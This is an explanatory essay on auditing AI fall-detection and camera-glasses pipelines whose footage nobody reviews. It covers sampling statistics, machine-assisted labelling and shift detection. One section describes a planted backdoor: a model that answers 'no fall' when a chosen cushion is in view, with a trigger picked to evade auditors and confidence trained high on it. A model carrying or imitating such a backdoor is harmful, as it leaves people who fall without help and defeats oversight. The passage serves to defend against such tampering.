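# Auditing AI vision systems whose footage no person will see

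## Cameras whose footage no person sees

A perception pipeline is the chain that leads from a camera's sensor, through one or more AI models, to an output. A home camera that detects falls might use one model to find the people in the sensor's image, a second to estimate the position of their limbs, and a third to decide between "fall" and "no fall". That decision is the pipeline's verdict on the image. A simple rule then turns a "fall" verdict into an alert on somebody's phone. A mistake early in the chain carries through to the end. If the first model mistakes a person on the floor for a rug, the later models won't assess that person.

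An audit of such a pipeline is meant to establish how often its verdicts are wrong, and in what circumstances. Auditors ordinarily compare the verdicts with the ground truth, meaning what was really in front of the camera, as far as a trusted source can establish it. That source is usually a person who looks at the image and records a judgement, or label. The method therefore requires an image and someone with the permission and time to look at it. With some new cameras, the auditor has either no image or no such person.

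### Why nobody looks

The oldest reason no person sees a camera's footage is that there is too much of it. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported in July that Meta was testing prototype "super-sensing" glasses, which would record audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that wearers could later ask an AI model about what they had seen or heard. At one photo every five seconds, one wearer's glasses would take 11,520 photos in a sixteen-hour day, and a million wearers' glasses would take about 11.5 billion. A reviewer who looked at each photo for one second would need more than three hours to get through a single wearer's day. Under the reported plan, Meta also would not store the raw footage, and the wearer could not retrieve it.

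In other cases people could view the footage, but the maker restricts how anyone may use it to protect privacy. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, November 2026) describes the protections on Google's new camera glasses, which are due on sale on 10 December. If a wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI model, a question about what is in view, software should first redact the face of any bystander, so that Gemini works only from the altered picture. Google also keeps these images out of the wearer's Gemini History and does not use them for AI training or ad targeting, according to *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026). These limits leave fewer images for anyone to check, but some may remain, since Pogorelec does not list a ban on human quality review. The redaction applies only to questions to Gemini, not to the photos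 and videos that wearers save, according to *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN story reprinted by KSL.

Deleting footage immediately goes further than restricting access to it, since no footage remains. The best-known example is an unreleased product, known so far only from a report. *Apple's Flirtation With Surveillance Tech Could Put Its Reputation to the Test* (Barr, 2026) relays the report by Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist known for leaks about Apple. He says the company is developing small home sensors that run at a very low frame rate and resolution and record no video, while an AI model interprets each scene. *苹果，正研发不“录像”的摄像头* (李, 2026) adds that the camera, code-named J450 and expected in 2027, would reportedly recognise members of the household and pets and give the owner only a text description. It is unclear whether all the processing would take place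 on the device. Gurman also notes that owners often need footage as evidence after a burglary, and that a sentence of text is a poor substitute. An owner who doubts the description would also have no picture to check it against.

A comparable camera, meant to detect falls among other events, is already in use in China. TeleAI, the AI institute of China Telecom, launched it in February 2026 for places such as public toilets, where ordinary cameras are unacceptable. According to *苹果摄像头* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site RFID世界网, it destroys the original images at once and warns relatives or carers within five seconds of a fall. *A Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Behavior Recognition System via Edge-Cloud Collaboration* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype on the ceiling of a public restroom. The device converts each image into a list of numbers and adds noise. A model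 in the cloud works from those numbers alone, and staff get a dashboard with head counts and text alarms such as "Smoking Detected". The paper explains at length why nobody could reconstruct the images, but it doesn't report how many falls the system misses.

### How reviewers of Meta's glasses became public knowledge

On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into the workers who help train the AI in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses (TechCabal, *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*). Workers in Nairobi at Sama, an outsourcing company under contract to Meta, had been viewing wearers' recordings. They told the journalists they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards in plain view. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for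 AI training. However, one worker doubted that the people in the clips knew the camera was running.

After the story appeared, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta in early March to ask how it processes, stores and reviews the footage, and Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Less than two months after the story, Meta ended its contract with Sama, and Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy on 16 April. Meta said Sama had fallen short of its standards, but Sama replied that it had received no notice of any failure. A Kenyan labour organiser called Meta's decision retaliation against workers who had talked.

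A class action followed in a federal court in California in March. On 31 August the plaintiffs widened it to cover bystanders whom wearers had recorded but who had never bought the glasses. Meta disputes the allegations, and as of September the plaintiffs had proved none of them in court. Meta told Hong (2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*) that it may review what people share with its AI to improve its products, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information.

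For a company planning a camera, all this is a strong argument for keeping people away from the footage. But the Nairobi workers were also doing part of an auditor's job. Besides labelling objects and scenes for training, they read transcripts to check whether the assistant had answered correctly, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. And they found a fault that nobody had asked them to find. Meta blurs faces automatically before annotators receive the images, yet the workers sometimes met faces in full view. A former Meta employee confirmed that the algorithms miss some, especially in difficult light. (The Next Web goes further and reports that the footage was not anonymised at all before review, which is hard to square with The Decoder's account of a blurring step that sometimes fails.)

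Face blurring is itself a perception pipeline, because a model has to find a face before software can blur it. This pipeline failed in poor light, and people learned of the failure only because they were looking at its output. A pipeline with the same weakness and no human viewer would harm fewer people's privacy each time it failed, but it could keep failing unnoticed for years.

### An invented fleet of fall detectors

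In an invented example, a company has 100,000 cameras in the homes of people at risk of falling. Each camera produces one verdict a minute, "fall" or "no fall", or 144 million verdicts a day in total. On an average day 100 people fall. For simplicity, each fall is visible in exactly one verdict, although in practice someone who stays on the floor for an hour would give the pipeline many chances to detect the fall. The pipeline catches 90 of the falls and wrongly reports a fall in one out of every 100,000 verdicts where nobody has fallen.

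| | Alert | Silent verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fall | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fall | 1,440 | 143,998,460 | 143,999,900 |
| Total | 1,530 | 143,998,470 | 144,000,000 |

In this table, sensitivity, the share of real events that the system reports, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate, the share of non-events that it reports as events, is one in 100,000, or 0.001%. The base rate, the share of all inputs that are real events, is 100 in 144 million, or one in 1.44 million.

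Both of the pipeline's own figures look good, and yet only 90 of its 1,530 daily alerts are real, about 6%. The base rate is responsible. With $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the false alarm rate and $b$ for the base rate, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is tiny, even a tiny $f$ can produce far more false alerts than real ones. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1.6 million. If it instead moved the same cameras and model to homes where falls are ten times as common, there would be about 900 real alerts alongside the 1,440 false ones, and the real share would rise to 38%. The share of correct alerts that a supplier advertises therefore depends on how common falls are among its customers as much as on its software.

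Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because a system that answered "no fall" every minute would score higher than the pipeline. It would make 100 mistakes a day, compared with the pipeline's 1,450.

False alarms are also easier to notice than missed falls. A false alarm prompts a phone call or a visit from a carer, so somebody knows within minutes that the pipeline was wrong. A household gets one about every 69 days, often enough to be a nuisance and draw complaints. A missed fall produces a silent verdict, one that raises no alert, so nobody has a reason to investigate. The 10 missed falls are among 144 million silent verdicts. Even if the company had kept every image and could legally show them to staff, a reviewer spending one second on each would need about 4,000 hours, or 500 eight-hour shifts, for every missed fall found.

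### What an audit looks for

The 10 missed falls and 1,440 false alarms are ordinary errors, meaning those a model makes under the conditions its developers tested. It may classify a dressing gown sliding off a chair as a fall, or miss a person sinking slowly down behind a bed. Such errors recur at a fairly steady rate, which an auditor could estimate if they could look at enough randomly chosen images.

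That number becomes outdated under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives differ from those people tested it on. This can happen when winter evenings darken the rooms, a software update alters the image compression, or the company starts selling to care homes full of wheelchairs and hoists. If such a change cut the fleet's sensitivity from 90% to 70% without affecting the false alarm rate, missed falls would triple from 10 a day to 30, but daily alerts would drop only from 1,530 to 1,510. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 39 in either direction, so nobody watching the total would notice anything odd. Whether a failure is an ordinary error or a result of distribution shift depends on what the developers tested. Meta's blurring failures in poor light are ordinary errors if the test material represented dim scenes well, and a case of shift if it did not.

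A planted behaviour, or backdoor, is a response that somebody has deliberately hidden in the model and that appears only in the presence of a trigger, a pattern or object chosen by the attacker. The fleet's model might, for instance, answer "no fall" whenever a certain printed cushion is in view and work correctly otherwise. If the cushion is in five of the 100,000 homes, those five together have one fall every 200 days at the fleet's average rate, so the backdoor has practically no effect on any fleet-wide figure, and a random sample of images would very rarely include the cushion. The causes of ordinary errors and shifts don't depend on the audit, but an attacker who knows how the auditor works can choose a trigger that the auditor is unlikely to meet.

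Any of these causes could explain a single missed fall, and the system's output would be "no fall" in each case. The cause matters because the repairs are very different, such as more training on slow falls, new testing in winter light, or a search for whoever tampered with the model.

### What is left when the images are gone

An auditor who arrives after deletion may still have several kinds of record. Which ones depends on choices that the maker took long before.

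- Verdicts, with a time and a camera number. They show a camera that has not raised an alert in two years, or a street where alerts doubled in a week. They do not show whether any one verdict was right.
- Confidences, the numbers with which a model grades its own verdicts, for example 0.55 or 0.99. Their worth depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. A badly calibrated model may give a missed fall 0.99 for "no fall".
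- Numerical summaries of the images. These range from average brightness to an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a model computes from an image, in such a way that similar images get similar lists. An auditor can use them to tell whether today's inputs resemble last year's.
- Device logs: power cuts, dropped frames, software versions. A camera behind a drawn curtain returns 1,440 verdicts of "no fall" a day, and only a log entry about a dark or blocked lens would set it apart from a camera in a quiet house.
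- Later consequences, such as an ambulance call, a hospital admission, or a daughter who finds her father on the kitchen floor. These come from outside the pipeline, which makes them the best evidence of missed falls. They are also late and patchy, and the records usually belong to somebody else.

TeleAI's own experience suggests that verdicts alone give managers too little information. Song, Tian and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* that the company's first privacy camera gave managers only text, such as "Detected suspected fighting behavior", and that when a real dispute arose, they could not work out from the text what had happened. The second version extracts features from the pixels that show people, then erases those pixels. It sends the cloud software the background with the people cut out, the position of each person's joints with a confidence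 for each joint, an embedding of the anonymised scene, and a stamp with the camera, frame and time. The software uses these to draw an animated outline figure in the room, so that a manager can judge whether an old person sat down slowly or fell.

The outline may well be enough to settle an argument about who pushed whom, but it is much weaker evidence about the pipeline's own mistakes, because the software draws the figure from joint positions that the pipeline itself estimated. If the pose model mistook a fall for a crouch, the manager sees a crouch. If the camera failed to find the person at all, the software draws no figure, and the manager sees a room with no one moving in it. The erasing step also depends on a model, which marks the pixels that belong to people. Anyone that model misses stays in the supposedly empty background image that the camera sends to the cloud.

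## Estimating error rates from a reviewed sample

To measure the pipeline's mistakes directly, people have to label original images, rather than outline figures, without relying on the pipeline's verdicts. Suppose the fall-detection company gets permission to keep a random sample of its images long enough for staff to label them. The required sample size depends mainly on how rare the mistake is.

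### What a clean sample rules out

Say reviewers label $n$ randomly chosen verdicts and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out every $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest rate that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

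For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of operations. After 300 operations without a complication, the true risk could still be 1%.

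By the rule of three, a small sample is enough to put a useful limit on the rate of common errors. A reviewer who spends one second per image can check 3,000 in 50 minutes, and if all the verdicts are right, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000. Missed falls are much rarer. Ten among a day's 144 million silent verdicts is a rate of one in 14.4 million, and to rule out a higher rate the company would need about 43 million clean reviews, or 1,500 eight-hour shifts. After one shift of 28,800 clean reviews, the auditor could conclude only that the pipeline probably misses fewer than 15,000 falls a day, which is uninformative because only 100 people fall each day across the fleet.

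The auditor needs slightly fewer reviews, about 34 million with no missed falls, if the question concerns one particular day and no verdict is reviewed twice. Each review then leaves one fewer verdict that could be a missed fall. But even the sample of 43 million is likely to contain no missed falls only if the pipeline performs much better than the limit. If the pipeline missed exactly ten falls a day, the sample would contain three of them on average, and it would contain none only one time in twenty. Finding three would be consistent with anything from about 2 to 29 missed falls a day.

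The 1,530 daily alerts are much easier to check. One person can look at all of them in 26 minutes, so the company can count its false alarms directly.

### Looking where the mistakes probably are

A random sample of silent verdicts consists almost entirely of quiet rooms. The company could instead give each silent verdict a risk score, based for example on the model's confidence or on a person's sudden disappearance from view. Suppose the score flags 14,400 of the day's silent verdicts, or one in 10,000, and these include 6 of the 10 missed falls. A reviewer can look at all 14,400 in four hours.

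That is a very good way to find missed falls, but it undercounts them. The company now knows of 96 falls, the 90 that raised alerts and the 6 that the reviewer found, so the system's sensitivity appears to be 90 out of 96, or 94%. The true sensitivity is 90%, because 4 more falls are among the 143,984,070 silent verdicts that nobody reviewed.

Stratified sampling avoids this error by taking a random sample from every group, including the unsuspicious one. If group $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of all verdicts and reviewers find an error rate $\hat\theta_j$ in their sample from it, the overall estimate is

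$$\hat\theta = \sum_j w_j\,\hat\theta_j .$$

The risk score only divides the verdicts into groups here, so it can be badly calibrated without biasing the result. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a language model, GPT-5.5, which had answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence in each answer. They knew every correct answer but used only 200 at a time, repeating the draw 5,000 times. When they took equal numbers from each confidence group, their estimate of the model's true accuracy of 80.5% was typically off by 4.6 percentage points. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the error fell to 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling was slightly better than not stratifying, while taking equal numbers was much worse.

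Importance sampling goes further and gives each input its own probability of review, $\pi_i$. Write $e_i = 1$ if verdict $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The inverse-probability estimator of the error rate among $N$ verdicts is then

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An error that had a one-in-50 chance of review counts as 50 errors, because on average 49 others like it went unreviewed. Averaged over all the samples the auditor might have drawn, the estimate is correct however poor the risk score, provided that every input had some chance of review. (Large online platforms use weighted samples of this kind to estimate how much of what people view breaks the rules.)

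In the fleet, the company could review all 14,400 suspicious verdicts and a random one in 10,000 of the rest in one eight-hour shift. On almost every day, the reviewer would find only the 6 falls among the suspicious verdicts, and the estimate would be 6. About once in 2,500 days, the random sample would include a missed fall, which would count as 10,000 and bring the day's estimate to 10,006. The estimates would average 10 over the long run, which is correct, but a single day's estimate is useless because the standard deviation is about 200 missed falls.

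A better risk score would help by leaving fewer falls in the unsuspicious group, but confirming how few remain would still require reviewing many unsuspicious images. A planted behaviour with a rare trigger is even harder to catch this way, because an attacker may have trained the model to be confident whenever the trigger appears.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) offers a related method for producing a correct set of labels, not just an error rate. It keeps the model's labels where the model's uncertainty is below a threshold and uses expert labels for the rest. To set the threshold, the method estimates how many wrong labels would remain, using an inverse-probability-weighted sample. That sample includes confident predictions, so if the model is often confidently wrong, the threshold drops and experts have to label more. The final share of wrong labels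 then stays below a set limit with a set probability, both chosen by the user.

### Checking only the alerts

Most companies with a product like this already have some labels, because carers follow up alerts and report whether anyone had fallen. These reports can't be used to calculate sensitivity. They include only falls that the pipeline detected, so the result would always be 100%.

Medical researchers know the problem from diagnostic tests, where doctors may order a biopsy only for patients with a positive result. They call it verification bias, and Choi and colleagues trace it to a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. The Begg and Greenes correction estimates the share of true cases separately for each test result, then scales it up to everyone with that result. Suppose the fleet produces $A$ alerts and $S$ silent verdicts. If a share $a$ of the checked alerts and a share $m$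 of the checked silent verdicts turn out to be real falls, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{a\,A}{a\,A + m\,S}.$$

With the fleet's true figures, this gives the correct 90 out of 100. But $m$ is hard to estimate because the company can learn it only from silent verdicts, and the rule of three applies in full to those.

The correction also assumes that, among verdicts of the same kind, the decision to check one doesn't depend on whether somebody really fell. Complaints break that assumption. If relatives' complaints lead the company to review 1,440 silent verdicts, and 5 of them show a fall, applying that rate to all 144 million would give an estimate of 500,000 missed falls a day. The 5 images can help an engineer repair the model, but they are almost useless for estimating the overall rate. The company should put verdicts that people complained about in a separate group and estimate the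 rate for the rest from a random sample.

### Letting a larger model label the rest

Human labels are scarce, so a company that keeps some images for a short time could have a larger model, one too expensive to put in every camera, do most of the reviewing. If the company treated that model's labels as the ground truth, the model's mistakes would go straight into the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that uses a small number of human labels to measure the error from those mistakes and subtract it from the estimate.

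Take a more common error than a missed fall: the pipeline's first model is wrong about whether anyone is in the room. For each image, let $Y = 1$ if a human reviewer says it was wrong, and $f = 1$ if the larger model says so. The company has $N$ images with only the machine label and $n$ images with both. The estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (f_j - Y_j).$$

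The first sum is the error rate according to the larger model. The second is the amount by which that model exaggerates, as measured on the images that people have also labelled. The variance of the estimate, which determines the width of its confidence interval, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the difference between machine and human labels. With human labels alone, the variance would be $\sigma^2_Y/n$.

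Suppose the first model is wrong in 10% of images, and machine and human labels differ in 2%, equally often in each direction. Then $\sigma^2_Y$ is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ and $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is 0.02. With millions of machine labels, the term with $N$ is negligible, and each human label reduces the error as much as $0.09/0.02 = 4.5$ human labels would without the machine labels. If people label 500 images, the 95% interval extends 1.2 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 2.6 without the machine labels. People would have to label 2,250 images to get the same precision on their own.

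When the machine labels are poor, this basic version can be less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight $\lambda$ for how far to rely on the machine. In the form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives,

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - \lambda f_j).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the same as the basic version. Any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate, even if the machine labels are biased. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is 0.89, which raises the worth of a human label slightly, to about 4.8.

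The company has to estimate the best $\lambda$ from the same few human labels, which adds noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out in *No Free Lunch* when this noise outweighs the gain. For normally distributed data, the correlation between machine and human labels has to be at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ to make up for the noise, which is 0.2 with 27 human labels and 0.1 with 102.

The rate of missed falls is again hard to estimate. If the company used its risk score as a machine label, counting every "suspicious" verdict as a missed fall, the label's correlation with the truth would be only 0.016, because nearly all of the 14,400 verdicts it marks as suspicious are correct. Even the best $\lambda$ would then reduce the variance by only one part in 4,000. A reviewer using the same score found six missed falls in four hours, so the score is far more useful for choosing which images people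 review than for replacing their labels.

Even when errors are common, a real machine labeller may not reduce the number of human labels an audit needs. Choi and colleagues tested this by having eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs. Their correction for the judge's mistakes, which is older than prediction-powered inference, estimates how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. The judge saved labels in 6 of the 56 pairs on text questions and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements of GPT-5.5's answers, yet an audit that relied on it would have needed four times as many human labels as an audit with no judge. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge could have scored 81% by accepting every answer, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

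### Choosing images as the review goes on

With active testing, reviewers don't fix the sample in advance. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how large the audited model's error is likely to be on each unlabelled image. The auditor draws an image at random, with higher probability where the predicted error is larger, and a person labels it. In many versions the surrogate then learns from the new label before the next draw. After $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ images, the estimated average error is

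$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m},$$

where $\ell_m$ is the error on the $m$-th image, $q_m$ the probability with which the auditor drew it, and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ the probability it would have had in a plain random draw from the images still unlabelled. If the auditor always draws that way, all the weights $v_m$ equal 1. An unlikely draw gets a larger weight, for the same reason as in importance sampling.

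In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tried this on four sets of short texts with budgets of up to 400 labels. Across all their settings, the median reduction in estimation error compared with random sampling was 32%, even though they never updated the surrogate. A surrogate a tenth of the audited model's size often worked well. One combination did badly, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. If a reviewer mislabels an image that the surrogate rated safe, the formula gives that mistake a large weight, so careless labelling can do more damage here than in a random sample.

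Results on images are more mixed. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) audited classifiers on two standard image collections, with 500 labels per audit and 1,000 repetitions. Ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling on both, probably because the surrogate was bad at predicting where the classifier would fail. Their method subtracts what a machine labeller can explain, as in prediction-powered inference, and then targets images where the remainder is likely to be large. It beat random sampling on both collections, except that one setting of $\lambda$ only matched random sampling on one collection. A camera company would be wise to compare any such scheme with random sampling on images it has already labelled.

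A company that reviews a few hundred images a week will also want to check the running result and stop once it is precise enough. But if the auditor calculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval at ten evenly spaced points during the review, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true error rate is about 19%, not 5%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true error rate, so the auditor can check after every label and stop at any time.

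One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine two gamblers for each candidate error rate, each starting with one coin. One bets that the labels will show more errors than the candidate rate implies, and the other bets that they will show fewer. If the candidate rate is the true one, both games are fair, and each gambler has at most a one in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 coins. The auditor discards a candidate as soon as either of its gamblers reaches 40, and the remaining rates form the interval.

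Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, used such bets to audit 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, an older confidence sequence needed 4,021 expert reviews in a typical run. Theirs needed 814 with random sampling, and 603 when experts mostly reviewed the combinations of species and camera station with the highest expected uncertainty. Choosing where to look helps only if errors are concentrated. On ReImageNet, a collection of general photographs, it cut the reviews only from 1,539 to 1,394. An ordinary interval with a sample size fixed in advance would have needed 748 there, so being able to stop at any time required more reviews.

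The Kenyan audit also shows why one overall error rate may not be enough. The original labels implied a biodiversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after the experts corrected them. Mistaking a cow for a lion adds a rare species to the record, so it affects the score far more than confusing two common antelopes.

After an audit, the company has to decide when to start another. *MLDemon* (2021) describes a system that keeps a running estimate of a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs and a small number of labels. Within a fixed budget, the system buys expert labels when they are needed to verify the model, not just at regular dates. A sudden drop in brightness across thousands of the fleet's homes would be a good reason to buy some. The company should still buy a few labels on a schedule, since a model can get worse without any visible change in its inputs.

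### Households that agree to a review

Privacy rules may allow the company to review footage only from households that consent. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 households consent and also report every fall, so nobody has to search for missed falls among the cases where the system raised no alarm. At the fleet's average rate, these households would have 730 falls a year, enough to estimate sensitivity precisely. But the estimate might not hold for households that didn't volunteer.

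Suppose the pipeline catches 95% of falls in well-lit homes and 80% in dim ones, and two thirds of the fleet's homes are well lit. Overall sensitivity is then 90%. If people in well-lit homes are more willing to volunteer and make up 90% of the panel, sensitivity measured on the panel will be 93.5%. After a year, the 95% interval would run from about 92% to 95%, which excludes the true value of 90%. A larger panel would narrow the interval but not correct the bias.

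The company can correct for this if it knows how bright all its homes are, which the cameras can record without keeping any images. It estimates sensitivity separately for well-lit and dim homes in the panel, then weights each estimate by that group's share of the whole fleet. This brings the overall estimate back to 90% but widens the interval from about 1.8 points either side to 3.3, because only 73 of the panel's falls happened in dim homes.

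The correction works only if volunteers in dim homes are like everyone else in dim homes. They may differ, perhaps because they more often live with a relative who keeps the floor clear, which gives the camera a better view of a fall. The company can compare volunteers and refusers on anything it records for both, such as alert rates or the model's confidence, but not on the model's sensitivity. Machine labels don't solve this, because the basic form of prediction-powered inference assumes that the images people label come from the same population as the rest. A panel of 2,000 also has only about a 10% chance of including any of the five homes with the attacker's cushion.

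### When nobody may look at anything

If auditors may not review any images, they can't use the images to narrow the error rate. Choi and colleagues give a formula for the range of accuracies consistent with an auditor's labels, without assuming anything about the unchecked inputs. With no labels, that range is 0% to 100%.

An auditor can still start from known falls instead of images. If one fall in twenty leads to a hospital admission, the fleet's residents will have about 300 such admissions in two months. With the residents' permission, the company could compare the dates and times of those falls with its log of verdicts. If the pipeline raised an alert for 270 of them, its sensitivity for falls of this kind is 90%, give or take 3.4 points. An auditor could not get this estimate from a few hundred randomly chosen silent verdicts, but can get it from 300 hospital records because each one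 starts with a known fall.

Hospital and ambulance records have their own biases. A fall that breaks a hip may look different to the camera from a slow slide off a chair, which is less likely to lead to a hospital admission. An alert can also prevent an admission by bringing a carer within minutes, so hospital records may include too few of the pipeline's successes. Ambulance records would include too many if carers made many of the calls because of an alert.

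A cruder check uses the expected number of falls. If carers confirm 90 alerts a day as real falls, and the company expects 100 falls based on surveys of similar people, it would estimate sensitivity at about 90%. But if the residents are frailer than the people surveyed and actually fall 130 times a day, sensitivity is only 69%. The company could also stage falls in front of some of its cameras, though the results may not hold for real falls.

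Other methods look for a decline without labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* proposes an alarm based on disagreement between models, with few false alarms when inputs change without hurting accuracy. Such an alarm can alert a company to a possible problem, but Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* that methods for detecting shifts can't measure how far performance has fallen without labels.

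## Detecting changed inputs and falling accuracy without labels

Without labels, an auditor can still try to check whether the images now reaching the model differ from those its developers tested it on, and whether the difference has made its verdicts worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate statistical test for each. In the fall-detection fleet, new sofas in 10,000 homes would change the images but might not affect any verdicts. A slightly foggy lens could hide falls while barely changing the average image.

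### Three kinds of shift

Let $X$ stand for an image and $Y$ for the ground truth about it. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed:

- Under covariate shift, the mix of images $P(X)$ changes, but the relation between image and truth, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. Winter evenings bring more dim images, but any given image is as likely to show a fall as it was in summer.
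- Under label shift, the base rate $P(Y)$ changes, but $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. If the company starts selling to frailer people, falls become more common, but each fall looks the way falls always did.
- Under concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. If the company decides to count a slow slide off a chair as a fall, yesterday's correct "no fall" becomes today's missed fall, on identical images.

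Unlabelled data contain the images $X$ but not the labels $Y$. Pure concept shift leaves $X$ unchanged, so no analysis of the images can reveal it. Covariate shift and label shift both change the images. Under label shift, for example, a fleet with more falls sends more images of people on the floor, but an auditor can't tell from the new mix alone why it changed. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

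### Comparing today's images with a reference

A two-sample test compares a reference sample, taken when the developers tested the model, with a sample from today. It estimates how often two samples from the same source would differ this much by chance.

The simplest version uses one number per image, such as average brightness. For each brightness level $x$, the auditor calculates the share of images darker than $x$ in the reference sample, $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and in today's sample, $F_{\text{now}}(x)$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

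$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{now}}(x) \right|.$$

With 200 images in each sample and no real change, $D$ exceeds 0.136 about one time in 20. If 40% of the reference images but 58% of today's are darker than some level, $D$ is at least 0.18, which is good evidence that the rooms have become darker.

In a large fleet this test is almost too sensitive. With 100,000 images on each side, the limit drops to 0.006, so one cloudy day could set off an alarm. The company should therefore decide how large a gap has to be before it matters. The test also assumes that images are independent, but the 1,440 images one camera takes in a day all show the same room, so using one image per home would be safer.

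Measuring brightness misses many changes, such as the arrival of wheelchairs. Embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers, contain more information but are harder to compare. One method trains a second model to tell reference images from new ones, then tests it on images it hasn't seen. If it sorts 120 of 200 correctly, the two groups probably differ, since random guessing would do that well only about three times in 1,000. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar images are within each group and between the groups. Dolin and colleagues warn that tests on data with many dimensions can easily miss real changes, and that the choice of test matters a lot.

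### Testing the model's outputs

Black-box shift detection applies the same kind of test to the model's outputs. The auditor needs only the probabilities the model assigns to each possible verdict, not the images or access to the inside of the model. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses a version of this method for comparison, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of these probabilities. Running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the auditor divides the permitted 5% false alarm rate by the number of tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction. The paper cites earlier work in which about 200 images were enough to detect artificial changes such as cropping and rotation.

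The method can miss a change that doesn't affect the outputs, such as a curtain drawn in front of a camera in a quiet bedroom.

The method goes back to a 2018 paper by Zachary Lipton and colleagues, who were interested in label shift. If falls still look the same, and sensitivity $s$ and the false alarm rate $f$ are therefore unchanged, the share of verdicts that are alerts, $q$, reveals the new base rate $b$:

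$$q = s\,b + f\,(1-b), \quad\text{so}\quad b = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose the fleet's alerts rise from 1,530 a day to 2,340. With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at one in 100,000, the formula gives 1,000 falls a day instead of 100, which would mean that the customers are frailer and the pipeline works as well as before. But alerts would rise by the same amount if people fell as often as before and a fault in the pipeline had raised the false alarm rate to one in 64,000. Carers who follow up the alerts could tell within a day which had happened, because about 900 of the alerts would be real in the first case and 90 in the second.

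### Testing every day

A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run once a day, gives about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 79% if the days are independent. If the company tests each of its 100,000 cameras separately, it can expect 5,000 false alarms every day.

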